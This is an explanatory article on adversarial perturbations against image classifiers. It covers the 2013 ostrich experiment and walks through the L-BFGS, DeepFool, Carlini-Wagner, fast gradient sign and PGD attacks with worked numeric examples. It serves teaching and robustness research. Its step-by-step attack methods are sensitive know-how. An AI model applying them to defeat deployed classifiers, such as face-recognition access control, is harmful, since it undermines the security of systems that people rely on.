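# Adversarial perturbations: how crafted noise makes an image classifier call a bus an ostrich

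## The ostrich experiment of 2013 and what an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus", "minibus" or "ostrich". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large collection of photographs. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, even though people still see the original object. The pattern of small pixel changes is called the perturbation.

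The ostrich experiment comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They used AlexNet, a network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image set. Its first guess was right for about six in ten test photographs, which was better than any earlier system, though low by today's standards.

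For each photograph, Szegedy and colleagues computed a perturbation by numerical optimisation and added it to the picture. The left column of their figure shows photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, and the right column shows the same photographs with the perturbation added. AlexNet classified every picture on the right as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The middle column shows the difference between left and right, magnified ten times and shifted so that mid-grey means "no change". The paper doesn't name the objects in the photographs. Captions in Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* label one as a school bus and another as a building, and University of Illinois course notes on neural networks describe the set as images of six different types, all made to classify as ostriches.

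Two details make the figure stronger evidence than such figures usually are. Szegedy and colleagues chose the photographs at random and state that they did no selecting afterwards, so the bus isn't a rare success picked from many failures. They also report that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that people could hardly tell from the original. One of the other networks had learned from about ten million YouTube images, and they had built a simple car detector on top of it. Slight changes to images of cars made the detector stop classifying them as cars. They don't explain why they chose the ostrich, but the method can target any class.

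The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. For their experiments on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues define distortion as the root mean square change, which is the square root of the average squared change in pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The caption under the ostriches doesn't repeat the definition. If the same definition applies, the average distortion is 0.006508 × 255 ≈ 1.66, or about 1.7 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This is very probably the right reading, because if 0.006508 were the mean square without the root, the typical change would be around 20 grey levels. People would notice a change that large, and Szegedy and colleagues call the perturbation "hardly perceptible" in the abstract. The root mean square reading also explains why the printed differences are magnified ten times. A difference of 1.7 levels would look like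 a blank grey square without magnification, and ten times that is just enough to see a texture.

### From pixels to a label

AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives a photograph as a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

The network passes this list through eight layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. Every layer but the last then replaces negative results with zero, so it turns its input $x$ into $\max(0, Wx + b)$, where $W$ contains the weights and $b$ the constants. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that they slide the same small grids of weights across the whole image. The first layer has 96 such grids, each covering a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, and each gives a large number where the patch matches its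 pattern. Later layers combine these matches to detect more complex patterns. In the last three layers, every output depends on every input, and the final layer turns 4,096 numbers into 1,000, one for each class.

Training sets AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights and constants, which then stay fixed. The trained classifier is a mathematical function that takes 150,528 numbers as input and returns 1,000 numbers, and the same input always gives the same output.

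Those 1,000 outputs are raw scores, or logits. They can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the network's confidence.

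Suppose a classifier with only three classes receives a photograph of a bus, first clean and then with a perturbation added. The logits below are invented, but the probabilities are calculated from them.

| Class | Logit, clean photo | Probability | Logit, perturbed photo | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 8 | 88.0% | 5 | 1.8% |
| minibus | 6 | 11.9% | 3 | 0.2% |
| ostrich | 1 | 0.1% | 9 | 98.0% |

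The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they would stay the same if every logit rose by 10. Because of the exponential, each point of lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a modest lead produces a lopsided probability. In the clean photo, the bus leads the ostrich by seven points, which gives odds of about 1,100 to 1. After the perturbation, the ostrich leads the bus by four points, which is enough for a probability of 98%. High confidence therefore means that one logit is a few points above the rest, and it doesn't measure how much the picture resembles an ostrich.

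Szegedy and colleagues printed only the labels for the images classified as ostriches, without probabilities. *Breaking Neural Nets with Adversarial Examples* (2018), a blog post, gives probabilities for a different network, which classified a clean picture as a school bus with 95% confidence and the altered version as an ostrich with over 98%. This single example shows that such confidence is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

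### Loss, gradient and decision boundary

Changing the network's answer on purpose requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how far the network is from giving the desired answer. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a chosen label. In the invented example, perturbing the photo lowers the loss for the label "ostrich" from 7.13 to 0.02 and raises the loss for "bus" from 0.13 to 4.02.

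The gradient measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input. It has one entry per pixel value, which makes 150,528 entries for AlexNet. If the entry for a pixel's red value is −0.02, then raising that value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0002. Because the network is a chain of simple operations, the rules of calculus give all the entries in one pass backwards through the layers, without testing pixels one at a time. Training uses the same calculus to find the gradient with respect to the weights, which the training program then adjusts. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph.

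Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, the 150,528 numbers in an image fix a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Distances and directions in that space are calculated the same way as on paper. The classifier divides the space into regions, one for each class, and the surface where the predicted class changes is the decision boundary. On the boundary between bus and ostrich, the two logits are equal and no other logit is higher. A perturbation moves the image from one point to another, and an attack succeeds if the new point is on the far side of a boundary.

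The length of the step depends on the norm, which is the rule used to measure it. Two norms matter most for images. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. If an image had three values and the perturbation changed them by 3, −4 and 0, the ℓ2 norm would be 5 and the ℓ∞ norm would be 4.

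These two can disagree wildly about what counts as small. The root mean square that Szegedy and colleagues report is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. For an image of AlexNet's input size, an average distortion of 0.006508 works out at an ℓ2 norm of about 2.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is roughly the length one gets by turning two black pixels white and leaving the other 50,174 alone. Under ℓ2 those two white dots and the ostrich perturbation are the same size. Under ℓ∞ the dots count as the largest change possible, whereas a perturbation that moved every value equally would count as 0.0065. (The real one is uneven, so its largest change must be greater than that. The paper gives no ℓ∞ figure.)

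Researchers usually fix a budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation they allow in a stated norm. Goodfellow (2018), a co-author of the 2013 paper, gives a more practical reason for the budget than keeping the change invisible. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he explains that counting a classifier's mistakes on altered images requires correct labels, and hiring people to label every image is slow and expensive. If the alteration is small enough, the original photograph's label still holds and a program can do the counting. He calls attacks and defenses under such a budget a toy game, useful for basic research but a poor model of what real attackers do. The altered bus photograph fits an older, narrower definition of an adversarial example, which requires the change to be small. Goodfellow prefers a definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

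### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

Szegedy and colleagues chose in advance which wrong class they wanted the classifier to output, in this case ostrich. Researchers call this a targeted attack, and the chosen class is the target class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success.

The invented example shows why the two differ in difficulty. On the clean photo the bus leads the minibus by two points and the ostrich by seven. Someone who only wants a mistake would most likely push towards "minibus", since that logit has the least to make up, and the result would be an error that a person could almost forgive. Someone who wants "ostrich" has to overcome the larger gap and keep the minibus from winning on the way. (A gap in logits isn't a distance between images, so the larger gap doesn't strictly guarantee the longer step.)

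The distinction matters in security. In Goodfellow's example of a door with face recognition, an intruder gets in only if the system mistakes him for someone who is allowed in. The older security literature uses different terms for this distinction. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call attacks "error-specific" or "error-generic" and reserve "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular inputs or users.

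### Why "noise" is a misleading word

The perturbation in the middle column of the 2013 figure looks like static on an old television, and people commonly call it noise. The Illinois notes describe such patterns as fairly close to random noise. This reasonably describes how the pattern looks but misleads about where it comes from.

The perturbation is calculated, with almost no randomness, from the photograph, the network's weights and the target class. Replacing the bus with a building, or the ostrich with a goldfish, gives a different pattern. Ordinary noise is random and doesn't depend on the picture or the network, which makes it a bad way to find such a perturbation. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise of comparable strength caused hardly any errors beyond those the networks already made.

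Each pattern is computed for one image and one network, but in the same paper some of the altered images also fooled networks that weren't used in the calculation.

### What the authors had expected

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see which characteristics a deep network had learned to detect. To find out, they searched for the smallest change that would move an image into another class, without intending to break AlexNet. If the smallest change from bus to ostrich had added a neck and feathers, it would have shown which features the network uses to recognize an ostrich. Biggio and Roli report that the team expected visible changes to the background or to the object's structure.

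The approach was closely related to activation maximisation, a visualisation technique that adjusts an image step by step until a chosen unit in the network responds strongly. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes the connection. Starting the procedure from random pixels can produce an unrecognisable texture that the network still classifies as, say, a bell pepper, while starting from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example.

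Szegedy and colleagues also described a theoretical reason to expect stability. Researchers had argued that deep networks generalise in a way that doesn't depend on closeness in pixel space. For example, the same bus seen from the front and from the side gives two lists of numbers that lie far apart, and a good network puts both in the same class. These arguments assume that the network also handles the easier case of images that are close together. Around any training image $x$ there should be some small radius ε such that every image $x + r$ with a perturbation $r$ shorter than ε still gets a high probability for the correct class. An imperceptible change to a photograph doesn't change what is in it, so a network that classifies a bus correctly from a new viewpoint should also do so after a change of 1.7 grey levels.

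AlexNet did well on photographs it had never seen, yet it failed on images indistinguishable from those photographs. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" discusses this puzzle and offers a tentative answer about where the failures lie. The authors conceded that they had no deep understanding of how often such failures occur.

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon University reading group, treats this as less of a paradox and suggests that the network is doing exactly what its designers trained it to do. Even ten million training images leave large gaps between them when there are so many dimensions, and training rewards correct answers only on the images, not in the gaps. The slides label this idea speculative. I think it removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why the network calls a bus an ostrich,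 because a function left free in the gaps might just as well have stayed constant there.

### Who found it first

In an interview published by Scale AI, Szegedy recalls that he discovered the effect in 2011 and set it aside for almost two years, until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out, and adversarial examples became the main part of the paper. Goodfellow's earliest written record of the work is an e-mail from 2012. He says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper.

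Nobody had made a fuss about such errors before, partly because errors were so common that a strange one didn't stand out. Goodfellow remarks in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that until recently nearly any input could fool an object recognition program, and people were surprised when a program worked.

In computer security, however, people had been fooling classifiers deliberately for a decade. Biggio and Roli trace this work back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, studied how to get spam past a filter. The filters of the time were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer who knew the weights could disguise the few words that counted most against the message, or add some that counted in its favour, and still keep the message readable. For a while, many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder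 to evade. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that the most aggressive evasion they could think of got only 0.025% of malicious files past one nonlinear detector, and they suspected that its nonlinearity protected it.

Later in 2013 the same two researchers helped show otherwise. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, used the gradient of the classifier's score to choose which features to change, within a limit on the total change. This method works for any classifier whose score has a gradient, linear or not. The researchers tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add material to such a file but can't safely remove any. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because their scores were so flat in places that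 the gradient gave no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, the search could continue and the networks could be evaded too.

They also tried the method on images, altering a handwritten "3" in steps of ten grey levels in total until a linear classifier read it as a "7". With the plain gradient, the altered digit only weakly resembled a "7" but still reliably fooled the classifier. With the extra term, it came to look like a mixture of the two digits.

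Researchers had published methods for fooling classifiers, including neural networks, with gradients before Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper at the end of 2013, as Goodfellow acknowledges. Biggio and Roli are right to complain that much of the later literature dates the field from that paper. But Biggio and colleagues had not attacked a large network trained on ordinary photographs, or produced a change too faint to see. Their limit for the "3" allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, an average of more than six per pixel. They wanted the classifier to misread the image confidently, so they had no reason to make the change as small as possible. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a misreading, and the changes they found were too faint to see.

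## How the perturbation is computed

Someone who can read a network's weights can look for a perturbation in two ways. One is to fix the outcome and minimise the size, by searching for the smallest change that makes the classifier answer "ostrich". The other is to fix the size and maximise the damage, by choosing a budget ε and searching within it for the change that raises the loss the most. (People who can't read the weights often compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers.)

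The ostrich pictures came from a search for the smallest change that would make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers later usually measured how well a classifier resists attack by searching for changes within a fixed size limit, because applying the same limit to every test image gives one error rate that they can compare between networks.

Both problems take only a few lines of arithmetic for a linear classifier, but nobody can solve either one exactly in a reasonable time for a large network. Several of the methods below therefore treat the network as linear, solve the easier problem, and either accept the error or correct it by repeating the procedure.

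### Four pixels by hand

Suppose a photograph has only four pixels, with brightness values (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3) on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier has only two classes, bus and ostrich. The classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −1, −3, 1.5) and adds up the products to get the ostrich logit minus the bus logit:

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = -0.85$$

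This difference is the margin. It is negative, so the label is "bus", and softmax gives the ostrich a probability of 30%.

Each pixel may now change by at most 0.12. Raising a pixel with a positive weight raises the margin, and so does lowering a pixel with a negative weight. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the change that raises the margin most moves all four by the full 0.12. The pixels become (0.72, 0.28, 0.58, 0.42). The margin rises by 0.12 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 1.5) = 0.9 and reaches +0.05, so the label is now "ostrich", with a probability of 51%. The direction of each pixel's change depends only on the sign of its weight, and the size is always 0.12, so the pixel with weight −1 moves as far as the pixel with weight −3.

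Finding the shortest change in the ℓ2 norm works differently. This norm measures the combined change across all pixels, so the shortest change alters pixels with larger weights more. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the margin is zero. The shortest path to it is perpendicular, which means changing each pixel in proportion to its weight. The weights have an ℓ2 length of √(4 + 1 + 9 + 2.25) ≈ 4.03, so a step of length 1 in that direction raises the margin by 4.03. Closing a gap of 0.85 therefore takes a step of 0.85 / 4.03 ≈ 0.21.

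| Change | Pixel changes | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step of 0.12 | +0.12, −0.12, −0.12, +0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | +0.05 |
| Shortest ℓ2 step | +0.105, −0.052, −0.157, +0.078 | 0.21 | 0.157 | 0 |

Each change is smaller than the other when measured in its own norm. The sign step has a uniform pattern because of the ℓ∞ norm, not because the budget is fixed. The smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is also a sign step, of size 0.85 / 7.5 ≈ 0.113.

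In a deep network, each pixel's effect on the margin depends on the image instead of being set by a fixed weight. The gradient measures these effects, but only for small changes to the current image. The methods differ mainly in how they handle this limitation.

### The 2013 search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues stated their problem for an image $x$, a perturbation $r$, a classifier $f$ and a target class $t$ as:

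$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = t \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. The condition $f(x+r) = t$ causes the difficulty. It is either met or not met, so while the label is still "bus" it gives no hint about which way to move. They therefore replaced it with a loss, which changes smoothly:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

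The loss pushes the image towards the ostrich region, and the term $c\,|r|$ keeps it near the original photograph. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" minimises their sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. L-BFGS uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function being minimised curves, and chooses the next step accordingly. The box constraint keeps every pixel value of the altered image between 0 and 1.

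The constant $c$ sets the price of size. If $c$ is too large, any change costs more than it gains and the image stays a bus. If $c$ is very small, size costs almost nothing and the algorithm keeps changing the photograph to gain ever more confidence in "ostrich". The four-pixel classifier is simple enough to solve for any $c$, taking $|r|$ as the ℓ2 length:

| $c$ | Length of the best $r$ | Margin | Label |
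|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.85 | bus |
| 2.5 | 0.09 | −0.49 | bus |
| 2 | 0.21 | +0.02 | ostrich |
| 1 | 0.49 | +1.11 | ostrich |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | +1.95 | ostrich |

The perturbation produces the target label only when $c$ is below about 2.02, and just below that value its length is almost exactly the 0.21 calculated by hand. The smallest successful perturbation therefore comes from the largest $c$ that still produces the target label.

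Szegedy and colleagues (2013) describe the search the other way round, as one for "the minimum c>0" for which the solution gets the target label. With $c$ in front of $|r|$, no such minimum exists in the four-pixel case, since every smaller $c$ also works and gives a larger change. The phrase would be correct if $c$ multiplied the loss instead. Given how small the published perturbations are, the slip is most likely in the write-up and not in the experiment. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the method with the squared length and describe the search neutrally, as one for the constant that gives the closest adversarial example.

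The substitution gives the exact answer for the four pixels because their loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the algorithm can stop at a low point that isn't the lowest. The distortion reported under the ostrich pictures is therefore an upper limit on the smallest distortion that would have the same effect. The method is also slow, because the optimiser has to run again for every trial value of $c$.

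### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, removed the constant altogether. Their method applies the perpendicular step from the four-pixel example repeatedly. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights $w$ and margin $g(x)$, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

With a margin of −0.85 and a squared length of 16.25, this multiplies each weight by about 0.052 and gives the second row of the first table.

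For a deep network, DeepFool calculates the gradient of the margin at the current image, uses it in place of $w$, and steps to where the boundary would be if the network were linear. Because the network is not linear, the step usually misses the boundary, so DeepFool recalculates the gradient at the new image and steps again until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually took fewer than three rounds. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image past it. In the four-pixel example, the extra 2% raises the margin from 0 to about +0.017.

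With more than two classes, DeepFool has to choose which boundary to aim for. It estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary in pixel space by dividing the logit gap by the length of that gap's gradient, then steps towards the class with the smallest estimate. The bus and minibus example lacked this conversion from logit gaps to image distances. Suppose the minibus logit is 2 points below the bus logit and the ostrich logit is 7 below, but a step of length 1 can close the minibus gap by at most 1 point and the ostrich gap by at most 5. The minibus boundary is then about 2 away and the ostrich boundary about 1.4, so DeepFool steps towards the ostrich.

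DeepFool moves an image into whichever other class is nearest. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' example, a whale becomes a turtle. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the user can't give DeepFool a target class. It therefore wouldn't make a classifier label many different photographs as ostriches, but it is well suited to measuring how close an image is to the nearest error.

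Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a perturbation's size as its length divided by the image's length, both in the ℓ2 norm. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed 2.3% on average and the 2013 method 2.4%. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, while the 2013 method took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool needed 0.19%. The comparison has no figure for the 2013 method on ImageNet.

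DeepFool does not claim to find the smallest possible perturbation. Its algorithm always takes the step that looks best at the current point, and a different first step might have led to a nearer boundary.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the 2013 idea of adding a size term to a loss, but tested which loss and which way of handling the pixel limits gave the smallest perturbations. Their ℓ2 attack solves

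$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x + r)$$

$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and κ (kappa) is a number that the attacker chooses. The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target. For the clean bus photo in the invented example, with logits of 8 for bus, 6 for minibus and 1 for ostrich, it is 8 − 1 = 7. It falls to zero when the ostrich draws level with its strongest rival.

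Here $c$ multiplies the loss rather than the size of the perturbation, so it works in the opposite direction from the 2013 constant. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) notes that a larger $c$ allows larger distortions. The best $c$ is therefore the smallest one for which the attack succeeds, and it is usually found by binary search, as *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes. Carlini and Wagner tried a range of values on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary.

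#### Why the loss uses logits

They compared seven losses on 1,000 random cases. The figures below are for MNIST, with a wrong class drawn at random as the target. The difference in logits succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 length of 3.47. The same difference taken between probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. The ordinary training loss, called cross-entropy, also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about a quarter longer, at 4.35. (Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven. Their own results support this only if one leaves out the losses that often failed.)

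Probabilities work badly because softmax is almost flat when the classifier is confident. In the clean bus photo, raising the ostrich logit by 0.1 narrows the logit gap by 0.1 but raises the ostrich's probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. For such a slight gain to outweigh the increase in the perturbation's size, $c$ must be enormous. Near the boundary, the probability changes quickly, and the same $c$ makes the perturbation's size irrelevant. When the loss was one half minus the target's probability, the average $c$ found by the search was about a million. Logits don't have this problem. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example.

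#### Keeping the pixels in range

Many optimisers, including Adam, don't accept limits on their variables. Setting stray pixels back to 0 or 1 after each step can disrupt an optimiser that builds up momentum from earlier steps. If the limit is put inside the loss instead, a pixel that goes past 1 gets stuck there, because changing it slightly has no effect and so its gradient is zero.

The Carlini–Wagner attack instead writes each pixel of the altered image as

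$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u_i) + 1\big)$$

and lets the optimiser adjust $u_i$. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every value of $u_i$ gives a valid pixel and the limits disappear from the problem. The trick is neat, but it contributed little to the attack's strength. With the logit loss, the average length was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with resetting after each step, and 4.11 with the limit inside the loss.

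#### The confidence margin

With κ = 0, the classification loss stops decreasing once the ostrich score equals the highest score of any other class, while the size term still favours an image closer to the original photograph. The result lies just across the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, points out that any further slight change could then undo it. A larger κ makes the optimiser continue until the ostrich score exceeds the next highest by κ. With κ = 4, the odds of ostrich against the next class are at least 55 to 1, but the perturbation is larger. A larger κ also helps when an attacker wants the image to fool other networks as well.

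The optimiser works with fractional pixel values, but an image file stores only whole grey levels. Rounding can therefore push an image that lies close to the decision boundary back into its original class. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and, where rounding had undone the attack, changed one pixel value at a time to restore it.

#### Cost and reach

Being this thorough takes a lot of computation. In the comparison of losses, each case took 20 rounds of search for $c$ with 10,000 optimiser steps per round, which meant up to 200,000 gradient calculations for one image. Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. In an extreme ImageNet example, Carlini and Wagner made the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of at most one grey level.

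Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image. The distilled networks still had adversarial examples, but the earlier attacks had missed them because of the way they searched.

The Carlini–Wagner attack can similarly fail when its assumptions about the network don't hold. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* had to change the formula for networks in which the highest output doesn't mark the predicted class. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) examines a network with a layer from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition. The attack's optimiser oscillated instead of settling, which made the network look more robust. The paper proposes a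 version of the attack adapted to that layer.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted to produce adversarial examples continually during training, but L-BFGS was too slow for that. They set a maximum size for the perturbation and looked for the most damaging change within that limit.

Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss for the correct label $y$, so that raising it makes the correct answer less likely. If the change $r$ is small, the gradient predicts the new loss:

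$$L(x + r,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i r_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for pixel value $i$. The first term is fixed, so only the sum matters. It has the same form as the margin in the four-pixel example, with $g_i$ in place of the weights. If each $r_i$ may be anything from −ε to ε, the sum is largest when every $r_i$ is ε in size and has the same sign as $g_i$. The altered image is therefore

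$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the whole gradient and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The next section takes up how large that sum can get when there are many pixels.

The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. As written, it is untargeted. To aim for "ostrich", the attacker uses the loss for "ostrich" and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce that loss.

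Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates on altered test images:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A shallow softmax classifier has no hidden layers, so its logits are linear in the pixels. In a maxout network, each unit calculates several weighted sums and outputs the largest. A maxout network without special training misclassified only about 1% of clean digits.

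The budgets in these tests allow clearly visible changes. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 moves pixels by up to 64 of the 255 grey levels, compared with an average of about 1.7 in the ostrich pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Since the digits are still legible, it is fair to count the misclassifications as errors, but the error rates don't measure the effect of changes that people can't see. The CIFAR-10 budget is harder to interpret because the preprocessing had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. An ε of 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of grey levels. For ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rate and showed one photograph, which GoogLeNet misclassified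 after a change of about one grey level.

The derivation is exact when the classifier is linear and has two classes, like the four-pixel one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case by training logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens. The perturbation raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25.

In a nonlinear network, the gradient at the original image becomes a less reliable guide as the step gets longer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets the sign method couldn't get every image misclassified, even with a very large ε. They also compared the size of its perturbations with DeepFool's, setting ε to the smallest value that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified. On the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, the sign method's perturbations averaged 12% of the image's length, against 2.3% for DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, the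 averages were 4.7% and 0.19%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sign method, because a single ε for all images gives most of them a larger change than they need, and because sign steps suit the ℓ∞ norm and not ℓ2. But a version of DeepFool for the ℓ∞ norm also found perturbations about two to three times smaller on all four networks where they compared the two methods. The sign method was faster, taking 0.18 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, about a sixth of DeepFool's time.

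### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take many small sign steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Carlini and Wagner credit Kurakin and colleagues with the basic version and report that it gave better results than the single step. The form that most researchers now use is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, traces to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues. For an untargeted attack within an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

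1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the original image, and reset any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the correct label at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the budget: wherever a value is now more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest allowed value. Reset values outside the range from 0 to 1 as before.
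5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, often 20.
6. Start again from a new random point, as many times as the computing budget allows, and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^k$ is the image after $k$ rounds and Π stands for the projection. For a chosen target class $t$, the plus becomes a minus and $y$ becomes $t$:

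$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, t)\big)\Big)$$

With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted versions move the image in the same direction, because whatever makes "bus" less likely makes "ostrich" more likely. With a thousand classes, the directions can differ, since the untargeted version may well end at "minibus" instead.

The four-pixel classifier shows what the projection does. With a budget of 0.12, steps of 0.03 and no random start, each step raises the margin by 0.03 × 7.5 = 0.225, so it goes from −0.85 to −0.625, −0.4, −0.175 and +0.05. A fifth step would move the first pixel from 0.72 to 0.75, which is 0.15 away from its original value, so the projection returns it to 0.72. The same happens to the other three pixels, and the image stops changing. It is the same image that a single step of 0.12 gave, because a linear classifier's gradient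 never changes and every step therefore goes in the same direction.

On a deep network the gradient changes from step to step, so the extra steps help. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested repeated sign steps on ResNet56, a 56-layer network, with CIFAR-10 images, and found that at a fixed ε the attack's success rate rose with the number of steps.

The random start and the restarts let the attack climb different peaks of the loss. A deep network's loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, and an attack that always starts at the original photograph will always climb the same one. Durgule reports that Madry and colleagues found that many random starts ended at similarly high losses. They took this as a sign that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

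### Where the steps stop helping

Durgule recorded every step of each PGD run, whereas attackers usually look only at the last image. He used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained one copy of the network on clean images and two others partly on images perturbed within budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each copy, he followed 3,000 correctly classified pictures through 20 steps, from one random start each. The main analysis used a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025.

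For all three copies, the average loss climbed in the early steps and levelled off before step 20. Durgule takes this as evidence that 20 steps were enough, but he doesn't test what caused the levelling. The method's arithmetic suggests two possible causes. With steps of a quarter of the budget, a pixel that always moves the same way crosses its allowed range in at most eight steps, and the projection then holds it at the limit, as in the four-pixel example. A pixel whose gradient changes sign at every step jumps back and forth by the same amount, because sign steps keep the same length even near a peak.

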